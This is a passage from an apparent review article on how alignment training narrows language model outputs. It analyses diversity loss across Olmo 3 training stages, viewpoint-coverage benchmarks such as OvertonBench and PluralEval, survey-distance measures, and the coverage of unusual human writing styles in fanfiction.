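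Supervised fine-tuning doubled the base model's score. After that, quality rose and dissimilarity fell, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Meta's own instruction-tuned model scored below the base model. The individual scores are therefore hard to reconcile with the large advantage of preference-tuned over supervised models in the paper's statistical summary. Across all twelve matched pairs of supervised and DPO models, the average difference in effective diversity for stories is only 0.02 points out of 100. The story results support the claim that Tülu's alignment training improved on the base model in most cases, but they provide little evidence that the preference stage added to the improvement. The code results provide stronger evidence that it did.

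### Three routes from the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three kinds of alignment training. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, and their supervised examples come from two other reasoning models. The Instruct models answer directly. Their training starts from the Think model after its supervised stage and adds examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

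Each model gave 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The table shows the change in mean pairwise embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers.

| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
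|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Peeperkorn and others' earlier study of stories, DPO caused the largest drop in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found this in neither route, although DPO still removed a large share of the Instruct models' diversity. The Think models had little left to lose by that stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the supervised examples explain the difference, since two teachers give a model a narrow range of answers to imitate. The Instruct model's supervised training even restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. But the two routes differ in more than their data, and the researchers didn't vary the data alone.

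The RL-Zero models also kept many of the base model's faults, which makes their 93% less impressive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved between 50% and 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some evidence suggests they also kept variety among good outputs. Among correct solutions on GSM8K, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics had 92% of the base model's diversity, while the Think model had 37%.

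Another experiment shows that rising diversity can reflect falling quality. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this didn't restore diversity, and their figures support this on most tasks, but not on summarization. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, nearly the base model's 0.35, but the share of its summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13%. Much of the recovered diversity may have consisted of bad summaries.

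### How much of the loss persists among correct answers

For tasks with an automatic checker, Karouzos and colleagues calculate the mean pairwise distance twice, once for all 16 outputs ($D_a$) and once for only the correct ones ($D_c$). The part of the loss that persists among correct outputs is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{aligned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{aligned}}}$$

On GSM8K, diversity across all solutions ($D_a$) fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Diversity among correct solutions ($D_c$) fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss therefore persisted among correct solutions. The paper treats the rest as quality control.

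The method gives sensible results in the example with answers A to D. A model that matched the filtered distribution would have a persistent share of 0%, because its acceptable answers would be exactly as varied as the base model's. The collapsed model has a persistent share of 73%.

The table compares the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report with shares calculated from their scores for the final Think and Instruct models. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short Python programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The last column shows how far diversity among correct outputs fell. Both calculated figures for HumanEval are for the Instruct model only.

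| Task | Persistent share, as reported | Persistent share, from final scores | Fall in diversity among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4% | 91–95% | 44–53% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% | 37–63% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% | 67–70% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 10% | 26% |

The reported figure for MBPP doesn't match the scores. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, the two parts may have been swapped. A separate comparison of program structure also suggests a substantial loss. Among correct MBPP solutions, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct.

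The last column matters because a small share of a large loss can still be considerable. On HumanEval, only about a tenth of the total drop persisted among correct programs, but the Instruct model's correct programs were still 26% less varied than the base model's. The share was small because the base model made so many different mistakes that removing them accounted for most of the drop. The persistent share describes what the total loss consists of, so an evaluator who wants to know how many good outputs disappeared should look at $D_c$ itself.

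### What the checkers miss

The division into good and bad losses is only as reliable as the definition of "correct". IFEval checks whether a response follows formatting instructions, not whether its content is true or sensible, so nonsense in the required format counts as correct. Some of the 83.4% that seems to be a loss of good responses may therefore be the removal of bad content.

For mathematics, the checker tests only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning passes. Some of the lost variety could therefore consist of bad arguments. The embedding also responds to wording and layout, which can differ between two solutions that use the same method, so a fall in $D_c$ doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a method.

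On HumanEval, the models' scores may come from different problems. The calculation needs at least two correct outputs for a prompt, but in 16 attempts per problem the base model solved only 14% of problems at least once, while the final Think model solved 96%. The base model's score therefore comes from a few problems, probably the easiest, which may allow fewer kinds of solution than the rest. If so, the comparison understates how much variety alignment training removed. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would be fairer but would leave few problems.

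Variety among wrong answers can also be useful. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of the base model's 16 answers to each GSM8K question, accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer can be the most common even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts. If the model had repeated a single error instead, that error could have outnumbered the correct answer. The same procedure raised the final Think model's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

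The most important limitation is that stories and contested questions have no checker, and these were among the tasks with large losses. Both final models kept 37% of the base model's diversity on stories and 22% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed subjects. Judges preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so quality clearly improved. But these preferences don't show whether the base model's set contained good stories that the aligned model would no longer write. For PRISM, Lake and colleagues' explanation could also apply, because similar answers might each contain several views, and the embedding scores alone can't show whether they do.

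### Sixteen samples from two models

A small example makes the results easier to reconcile. Suppose a base model and an aligned model each answer a prompt 16 times. The base model gives 12 different invalid answers and 4 valid ones. Two of the valid answers are the same, so 3 are distinct. The aligned model gives 16 valid answers, 5 of them distinct. One appears 12 times and the other four appear once each.

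| Measure | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers | 3 | 5 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Share of all pairs that differ | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Someone who can look at only 16 answers gets more distinct valid ones from the aligned model, as Shypula and colleagues found for code. But they and Karouzos and colleagues also found that the aligned model's valid answers repeat each other more often. The persistent share here is 71%, so most of the measured loss of diversity remains after removing the errors.

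The counts of valid and distinct answers don't determine how repetitive a model is. If the aligned model had given its five distinct answers 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 times, 85% of its pairs of valid answers would differ, slightly more than the base model's 83%. Only 5 in 16 of its valid answers would be distinct, compared with 3 in 4 for the base model, but that proportion falls automatically as the number of valid answers grows. Shypula and colleagues therefore switched to comparing pairs when they examined valid programs alone.

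Drawing more samples could reverse the first result. Suppose each valid answer from the base model is equally likely to be any of ten possibilities. Four valid answers would include 3.4 distinct ones on average, close to the three in the example. Drawing 64 samples would yield about 16 valid answers, with 8.1 distinct ones on average. The aligned model would still give at most five distinct answers if those were the only ones it could produce.

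To measure what alignment training removed, an evaluator should compare equal numbers of valid answers from the base and aligned models on the same prompts, which may mean sampling the base model many more times. Someone choosing which model to use should instead compare equal numbers of attempts, because invalid answers also take up the user's time.

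## Measuring the loss of minority viewpoints

No program can check an answer to a contested question, so researchers can instead ask people to write down what they think and then judge whether a model's answer represents them. Researchers group people who share a viewpoint, and coverage is the fraction of these viewpoints that the model represents.

### Coverage and validity of viewpoints

Let $w_v$ be the share of people who hold viewpoint $v$, and let $c_v$ be 1 if the model represents that viewpoint and 0 if it doesn't. With $V$ viewpoints in all, there are two ways to calculate coverage:

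$$\text{unweighted} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v c_v, \qquad \text{weighted} = \sum_v w_v\, c_v$$

Suppose 70% of people hold viewpoint X, 20% hold Y and 10% hold Z.

| Viewpoints represented | Weighted coverage | Unweighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 70% | 33% |
| X and Y | 90% | 67% |
| Y and Z | 30% | 67% |

Weighted coverage is the share of people whose view the model represents, so losing a viewpoint held by 1% of people lowers it by only one percentage point. Unweighted coverage counts every viewpoint equally, which makes that loss easier to detect, but it gives the same score to a model that omits only the majority's view as to one that omits only the smallest group's. Unweighted coverage also depends on what counts as one viewpoint, as with "navy" and "navy blue". If Z were split in two, the score of a model that represents only X would fall from 33% to 25% on unweighted coverage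 but stay at 70% on weighted coverage.

A model could get full coverage by listing every imaginable opinion, so coverage has to be measured together with validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. If a model offers ten views and six match something a participant believes, validity is 60%. People outside the sample may still hold the other four. A view held by 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being absent from a sample of 60 people, so a small survey makes validity look lower than it is.

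Both measures can apply to one response or to a set of sampled responses. If a model argues for X in one response, Y in a second and Z in a third, each response covers one of the three viewpoints, and the set covers all of them.

### OvertonBench

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether they felt represented. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 are about religion, family, work and other everyday values. The 1,208 participants were representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

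Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. They first wrote a short statement of their own view. They then read responses from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

A clustering program identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, using a method from Polis, an online consultation system. Because the program ignores the wording of the statements, it avoids the problem of embeddings that place opposite opinions close together. It found between 3 and 19 viewpoints on each political question, with an average of 9.6. The average on the other questions was 7.1. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some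 of that gap results from grouping people by their votes, and the 49% agreement across groups suggests that many of the viewpoints overlap.

A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". This is a demanding standard. If 60% of a group give a response 5 and the other 40% give it 1, the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint doesn't count as covered, even though most of the group feel fully represented.

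The table gives average coverage for each model, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

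The differences between models are small. On the unweighted score, only Gemma differed significantly from the average. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 was significantly above average and only Gemma was significantly below it. The ranking also changes with the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest unweighted score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest, but DeepSeek V3 came first on the other 45 questions.

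Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these scores with simple reference points. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give an unweighted score of 0.169, and every model scored higher. Always covering the largest group would give a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Pooling the responses of all eight models raised unweighted coverage to 0.687, so the models did not all miss the same viewpoints.

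Surprisingly, models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, and on gun control, seven of the eight models covered no viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Balanced answers could be another reason. If a response gives equal space to six positions, people may find their own view there and still feel only partly represented. A low score on OvertonBench therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the responses left views out.

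The results for single questions also show why weighting matters. On climate policy, the program found four viewpoints, and five models covered one each, for an unweighted score of 25%. The covered viewpoint belonged to 80% of participants for o4-mini, but to 5% for each of the other four models. Some viewpoints belong to only one person. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% for satisfying a group that consisted of one participant out of about 60 (1.7%). Unweighted coverage counts that person's opinion as much as the majority's, although one person's rating is weak evidence about others who hold the same view.

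Lowering the threshold changes the ranking somewhat. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried four thresholds between 3.6 and 3.9. The top three models stayed the same, but the typical Kendall's tau between the new and original unweighted rankings was 0.64. With eight models, that is equivalent to about 5 of the 28 pairs changing order.

### Can a model stand in for the participants?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's written statement and their ratings of the other models' responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting the average of the participant's other ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

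They then replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and recalculated the scores. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. This overstates the agreement, because the other seven models kept their human ratings each time. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

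Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose using the judge to discard weak candidates during development, before a final human study. It may still be useful for that, but it is too unreliable to show that one particular model represents more viewpoints than another. Its scores for newer models, such as 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, are best treated as provisional.

### Viewpoints from online discussions

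*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads in forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. Its method, PluralEval, automatically splits the comments into single opinions, groups them and summarises each group. The model under test then lists a set number of opinions that people might have about the same question, and a language model checks which of them match a group. Recall is the share of groups that the list matches, and it measures coverage. Precision is the share of listed opinions that match a group, and it measures validity, for which OvertonBench has no equivalent metric.

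Asking for a list of ten opinions tests what a model can produce on request, while OvertonBench tests what it produces when someone only asks the question. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, which would mean that it can still produce minority views but seldom does so unless asked for them.

Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the user revealed a belief. They also asked models which of two opinions was more popular on Reddit. In one version of this test, which used a forum about personal disputes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. An evaluator who uses only neutral questions will therefore overestimate how many viewpoints models present to users who reveal a belief.

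Automatic matching can overstate how many viewpoints a model covers. In Mundada and colleagues' check of 100 pairs of opinions, the matching model agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it was too lenient, accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. They argue that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to all of them. However, it also shrinks the differences between models. If the matcher wrongly accepts 30% of the viewpoints that a model misses, true coverage of 40% is measured as 58% and true coverage of 60% as 72%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. A model that writes vaguely might also gain more from leniency than one that makes precise claims.

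The measurement depends on whose viewpoints are collected as well as on how they are matched to the model's outputs. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the measurement cannot detect the loss of a viewpoint that nobody posts there.

### Single topics and combined perspectives

A person's viewpoint is usually a combination of opinions. One reader may find a novel's plot gripping and its characters thin, while another finds the plot dull and the characters wonderful. If a model writes only reviews that praise both or criticise both, it expresses all four opinions, so its coverage of single opinions is 100%, but it reproduces neither reader's view.

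Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured both kinds of coverage with book reviews from Goodreads. They took 1,500 human reviews for each of 100 books, set 500 aside and split the other 1,000 into sentences. They clustered the sentences to find the topics that readers raised about each book. They counted how many sentences in each review fell under each topic, and used these counts to group the reviews into five clusters, which they call perspectives.

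Five small models wrote 100 reviews of each book. Some prompts asked only for a review, and others assigned each review to a different fictional person, or persona.

| Model | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
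| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |

With personas, Gemini raised nearly every topic that human readers did, but its reviews fell into fewer than two of the five perspectives on average. OLMo 2 1B at a high temperature covered the most perspectives of any setup, at 51.6%, while the human reviews that Majer and colleagues had set aside covered 97.6%.

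This gap is large, but some of it may come from the method. The descriptions count sentences instead of using proportions, so a review with two sentences about the plot and one about the characters looks very different from a review with twenty and ten, even though the balance is the same. Human reviews range from a single line to an essay. If the models' reviews were all of similar length, they would fall into few clusters for that reason alone. The unequal samples could also widen the gap, because 500 human reviews of each book are more likely to include a rare perspective than a model's 100. Repeating the analysis with proportions and with 100 human reviews per book would show how much of the gap remains.

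Sentiment scores are separate evidence that the models' reviews left out criticism, which was common in the human reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, human reviews of ten of the books averaged 0.03, so praise and criticism roughly balanced. GPT-4.1 mini's reviews averaged 0.92 with the plain prompt.

### Coverage for each social group

Weighted coverage for the whole population can conceal a group that the model serves badly. To find such a group, an evaluator replaces each viewpoint's share of the population with its share of the group $g$:

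$$\text{coverage}_g = \sum_v w_{v \mid g}\, c_v$$

In the example with viewpoints X, Y and Z, suppose that a religious minority makes up 10% of the population, and that 20% of its members hold X, 10% hold Y and 70% hold Z. A model that represents only X still has an overall coverage of 70%, but its coverage is 20% for this minority and about 76% for everyone else.

Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed work available up to October 14, 2026, found no eligible study that measured Overton pluralism for separate social groups. One obstacle is a shortage of respondents. In a survey the size of OvertonBench, a group that makes up 13% of the population contributes about eight people per question. If four of the eight feel represented, the true share of the group that feels represented could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 people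 from the group, or roughly 740 participants per question in a representative sample. For a group that is 1% of the population, it would take 9,600 participants per question.

Researchers can recruit extra people from small groups, which is much cheaper than enlarging the whole survey. They can also pool ratings across questions. If eight people from a group answer each of 60 questions, the resulting 480 ratings are enough for a reasonable estimate of how well the model represents the group overall, but not on any single question.

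A study that measures the effect of alignment training should have the same people rate answers from both the base model and the aligned model. Someone who gives low ratings to everything will then lower both scores, so the difference between them will be more precise than either score alone.

### Matching survey proportions

Surveys offer another way to compare a model with people. The evaluator puts a survey question to the model many times, or reads the probability it gives to each option, and compares the result with the share of respondents who chose that option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with multiple-choice surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), and Meister and colleagues (2025) used rating scales. One common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

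$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left| w_v - q_v \right|$$

where $q_v$ is the share of the model's answers that express viewpoint $v$. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model and the people have no answers in common.

This measure can give very different results from coverage. In the table, which uses the same example, a viewpoint counts as covered if it appears anywhere in a large set of samples.

| Model's answers (X, Y, Z) | Unweighted coverage | Distance from survey |
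|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 33% | 0.30 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 100% | 0.36 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 100% | 0 |

A model that gives only the majority's view is closer to the survey than one that expresses all three views about equally. A developer who chose between them by survey distance would pick the one that had lost both minority viewpoints. Coverage is the better measure for finding views that have disappeared, although distance is better for someone who wants to use a model to estimate public opinion.

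Surveys are practical because nobody has to cluster opinions or judge whether two texts match, and large existing surveys have enough respondents to report results for many social groups. Their main weakness is the fixed list of options. A viewpoint that the survey's designers left out cannot appear in the results, and a model that picks one option when forced to choose may still discuss the others when it writes freely. Majer and colleagues add that counting answers omits how people frame an opinion and which considerations are decisive for them.

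### False views

OvertonBench includes every viewpoint that its participants hold, so a model loses points for leaving out a harmful or mistaken one. On gay conversion therapy, the eight models covered between 2 and 5 of the 13 viewpoints, an unweighted coverage of 15% to 38%, but the viewpoints they covered belonged to more than 80% of participants. The score is the same whether the missing viewpoints are thoughtful objections, harmful beliefs or both.

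If evaluators can show that a rare view is false, they can remove it from the reference, just as a filter removes unacceptable outputs from the base model's distribution. Suppose Z in the example rests on a false factual claim. With Z removed from the reference, a model that represents only X has an unweighted coverage of 50% and a weighted coverage of 78%. Because the removal changes the score without any change in the model, evaluators should report coverage with and without the excluded views and publish a list of those views. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) accept in *Narrowing the Horizon* that some exclusions are desirable, but note that this leaves open who decides what counts as harmful or valuable.

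A response may also have good reason to mention a false view that evaluators have removed from the reference. For a reader who has heard that vaccines cause autism, an answer that describes the claim and explains the evidence against it may be more useful than one that ignores it. Evaluators can therefore record whether a response reports a view or asserts it.

### Caricatures

Someone might want lower immigration because housing in their town is scarce. A response that says "some people are afraid of foreigners" addresses the same topic and takes roughly the same side, but that person would not recognise their view in it. A lenient matcher like PluralEval's could easily count the view as covered. OvertonBench handles this case better because the people who hold the view decide whether the response represents it.

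A response can also describe an argument fairly but misrepresent who holds it, for example by saying that older people believe it when only a minority of them do. Participants in OvertonBench might not penalise this, because they rate how well the response represents their own perspective, not what it says about others. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a group label while exaggerating differences that the data don't support. An evaluator can check each attribution against survey results for the group it names. Saying that rural voters oppose a policy when only 52% of them do is technically correct but misleading, because the group is almost evenly split.

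### Listing every view and endorsing one

A response can describe three viewpoints accurately and then conclude that one of them is right. A measure based on mentions counts all three as covered, but a survey comparison might record only the conclusion and miss the other two.

Such texts are difficult for automated judges. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests models on 3,810 arguments about 100 controversial topics, built from structured online debates and Reddit discussions. The models had to count the distinct opinions in a text, match arguments to the opinions they support and identify the overall stance of a mixed discussion. They tended to overcount viewpoints and to misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion. A judge that makes these errors could credit a response with views that the response mentions only to dismiss.

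People's judgments of bias alone can't show whether a model covers a range of viewpoints either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their viewpoint coverage scores on the political questions with an earlier study in which people judged whether responses leaned towards Democrats or Republicans. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of 0.41, but with only seven models this could easily be chance. Still, the two measures can differ because a bland answer may avoid offending anyone without representing anyone's views.

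For each viewpoint, it is more informative to record both whether the response presents it fairly and whether the response endorses it. If 100 samples all present viewpoints X, Y and Z and all endorse X, the model covers every viewpoint but reaches only one conclusion. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, since the model should endorse X if the evidence clearly favours it.

### Which gaps can be blamed on alignment?

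OvertonBench, PluralEval and the study of book reviews all tested models after alignment training, but not their base models. They show that the aligned models represent only some of the viewpoints people hold. The missing viewpoints could already have been rare in the pretraining data or in the base models' outputs. Mundada and colleagues leave a comparison of models before and after alignment to future work.

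*POW* (2025) used indirect writing tasks to find out which political positions models would express. Most models seemed unable or unwilling to argue for positions on the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Some providers' models expressed a wider range than others, which suggests that developers' choices matter. Those choices include the pretraining data as well as the alignment training, so these differences, too, may not be due to alignment training alone.

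Some studies have compared aligned models with their base models. Lake and colleagues found that aligned answers more often presented both sides of a question, and Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to contested questions became much more alike. Neither group checked its results against the views of a sample of people. Peter and colleagues also compared models before and after training and identified which ideas became rarer.

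The researchers tested eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. Each model answered 64 versions of a request to describe the best solution to climate change in one sentence, 50 times per version. The researchers used a language model to extract the solutions from each answer, then sorted them into 48 topics with a mixture of manual and automatic labelling that was 89% accurate. They then used a statistical model to estimate how alignment training changed the odds of an answer mentioning each topic, allowing for differences between model families and prompts.

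Renewable energy became more common after alignment training, while alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear power became rarer. The paper says that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 raises that to about 92%, a 4.6-fold increase. The figure also comes from comparing small base models with much larger aligned ones, so it combines the effects of size and training. The comparison between models of similar size better isolates the effect of alignment, and it shows the same three topics declining.

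In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, landlord reform and pension reform became rarer, while universal basic income and retraining became more common. The change in odds for landlord reform would reduce a topic that appears in 10% of answers to about 0.5%. But this test included only the larger aligned models, so it can't separate the two effects.

These results come closest to showing that alignment training removes particular minority views, though answers on the same topic can express different viewpoints. An answer that mentions nuclear power could present it as essential or as a last resort. The prompts also asked for the best solution in one sentence, which left little room for alternatives. An aligned model that almost never gives landlord reform as the best answer might still include it in a list of ten options. Asking both the base model and the aligned model for lists as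 well as single answers would show whether alignment made the model less likely to choose some answers as best or unable to produce them at all.

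## Measuring the loss of rare styles and unconventional writing

People can usually sum up an opinion in a sentence, so researchers can collect opinions and check a model's answers against them. Styles are harder to list. Someone who tells a story in clipped fragments may have no name for the style, and no survey covers it. Researchers can instead compare a model's texts with a large collection of human writing and look for human texts that are unlike any of the model's.

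### Three creative tasks

Yang and colleagues made this comparison with uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated nouns, and Harry Potter fanfiction of 200 to 250 words. The human stories came from Archive of Our Own, a website for fan writing. The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures, for a total of ten setups. For the rope and fanfiction tasks, they compared 2,000 outputs from each setup with 2,000 human texts and used another 2,000 human texts as a baseline. For the word lists, each of these sets had 500 lists. A human text counted as covered if a model output fell within the fixed radius described earlier.

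The table gives averages over the ten setups.

| Task | Model outputs inside the human region | Second human sample inside it | Human texts covered by models | Human texts covered by second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 94% | 90% | 35% | 89% |
| Unrelated nouns | 98% | 93% | 39% | 89% |
| Fanfiction | 97% | 90% | 47% | 89% |

The models' outputs fell inside the region covered by the human reference set more often than new human texts did. About one in ten new human texts was unlike anything in the reference set, so a model whose outputs almost never fall outside the region is more conventional than people are.

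The best single setup for fanfiction covered 55% of the human stories. Combining the 20,000 stories from all ten setups raised this to about 69%, still well below the share covered by 2,000 human stories.

A diversity score would have ranked the setups differently. For fanfiction, the rank correlation between how much a setup's stories differed from one another and how much human writing they covered was only 0.35.

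### Central and peripheral writing

Yang and colleagues also checked whether models were more likely to miss unusual texts. They gave each human text a score that rises as the text becomes more isolated:

$$s = z(\bar d_{15}) + z(d_{15}) + z(d_c) + z(\mathrm{LOF}) - z(1/\bar d_{15})$$

Here $\bar d_{15}$ is the average distance to the 15 nearest human texts, $d_{15}$ is the distance to the 15th, and $d_c$ is the distance to the centre of the whole collection. LOF, the local outlier factor, is high when a text's surroundings are sparser than those of its neighbours. The function $z$ puts all five quantities on a common scale.

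They then ranked the texts and divided them into ten equal groups. The table compares the three most peripheral groups with the other seven, using the best setup for each task. The figures for the central 70% follow from the overall and peripheral results.

| Task | Central 70%: humans | Central 70%: model | Outer 30%: humans | Outer 30%: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 98% | 77% | 67% | 27% |
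| Unrelated nouns | 100% | 89% | 65% | 15% |
| Fanfiction | 100% | 68% | 62% | 26% |

The method itself causes some of the drop towards the edge. Three of the five terms measure how crowded a text's surroundings are, and a text with few neighbours is hard for either people or the model to match within a fixed radius. The human sample shows the size of this effect, as its coverage of fanfiction fell by more than a third at the edge. The model's coverage fell by more than three fifths.

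A small study could have missed this pattern. With 200 stories from each source, the model covered 61% as many peripheral stories as the human sample did, and 54% as many stories overall. With 2,000 from each, the peripheral figure fell to 41% while the overall figure rose to 62%. The peripheral figure fell because additional human stories kept covering new parts of the periphery, which additional model stories mostly failed to do.

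Peripheral texts are far from other texts in an embedding that mainly represents meaning, so they are not necessarily in a rare style. An ordinary story could be peripheral because its subject is odd, and an oddly written story could be central if it is about Harry and Hermione.

### What the missed passages have in common

Yang and colleagues compared the 1,085 human passages covered by the best fanfiction setup, Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1, with the 915 that it missed.

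| Feature | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Harry Potter character | 89% | 60% |
| Names a place from the books | 37% | 18% |
| Introduces characters from outside the books | 10% | 19% |
| Average share of dialogue | 32% | 25% |
| Average share of sentence fragments | 26% | 34% |
| Romance between a man and a woman | 32% | 26% |
| Romance between two men | 33% | 36% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The difference for romance between a man and a woman was in the same direction for all five models, though for one it was small enough to be due to chance.

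The large differences in names may partly reflect the embedding. If most of the model's stories mention Harry or Hogwarts, a human passage that names neither will tend to be far from them in the embedding, even if its style is ordinary. Replacing every name with a placeholder and repeating the analysis would show how much of the gap remains. The difference in fragments is more relevant to style, but it comes from an automatic count that can't distinguish a deliberate fragment from a mistake.

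### An audit of matched pairs

To see what a match means to readers, Yang and colleagues took 100 human texts from each task and paired each one twice, once with its nearest model output and once with its nearest text from the second human sample. The model had covered half of the 100 texts. Two people and two language models judged all 600 pairs without knowing where the texts came from. The table shows how often they called a pair clearly similar.

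| Aspect | Model output, text missed | Model output, text covered | Nearest human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope: same use | 23% | 77% | 83% |
| Fanfiction: theme | 32% | 52% | 62% |
| Fanfiction: character or setting | 19% | 45% | 50% |
| Fanfiction: relationship | 22% | 40% | 57% |
| Fanfiction: event | 11% | 32% | 42% |
| Fanfiction: style | 24% | 43% | 70% |

Coverage works well for the rope task, where a match usually means the same idea. For fanfiction, however, fewer than half of the covered passages had a nearest model story in a clearly similar style. The 70% for human pairs includes passages that the model missed, so the fairest comparison is with the model's average over covered and missed passages, about 34%. The gap of 36 percentage points is the largest for any aspect of fanfiction, which suggests that the 47% coverage figure overstates how much of the human range of style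 the models reach.

The exact figures are uncertain because only 50 covered passages contributed to the 43% and the evaluators agreed only moderately. The two human evaluators found a clear similarity of style in 56% of covered pairs, which implies about 30% for the two language models. The story closest in meaning may also not be the closest in style, so the model's 2,000 stories could include a better stylistic match. One could search for one with a style embedding. Yang and colleagues repeated their main analysis with two other embeddings and got similar results, but those embeddings also represent general meaning.

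### Can the gap be blamed on alignment?

Like OvertonBench, Yang and colleagues' study included no base models, so it can't show what alignment training removed.

Every model received the same short request for a Harry Potter story, while the human stories came from Archive of Our Own, where people chose their own subjects and wrote for readers who knew the site's conventions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the differences in fragments, exposition and endings. They also had no record of who wrote each story, so one person's stories could appear in both human samples and make people seem better at covering one another's work.

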